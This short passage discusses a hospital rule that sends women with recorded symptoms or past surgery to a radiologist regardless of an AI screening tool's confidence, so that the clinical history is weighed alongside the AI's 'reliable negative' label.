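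A hospital could add a rule that sends every woman with a recorded symptom or past surgery to a radiologist, however certain the AI is. The radiologist would need to see the symptom or surgery alongside the AI's result, since a label such as "reliable negative" doesn't account for either.
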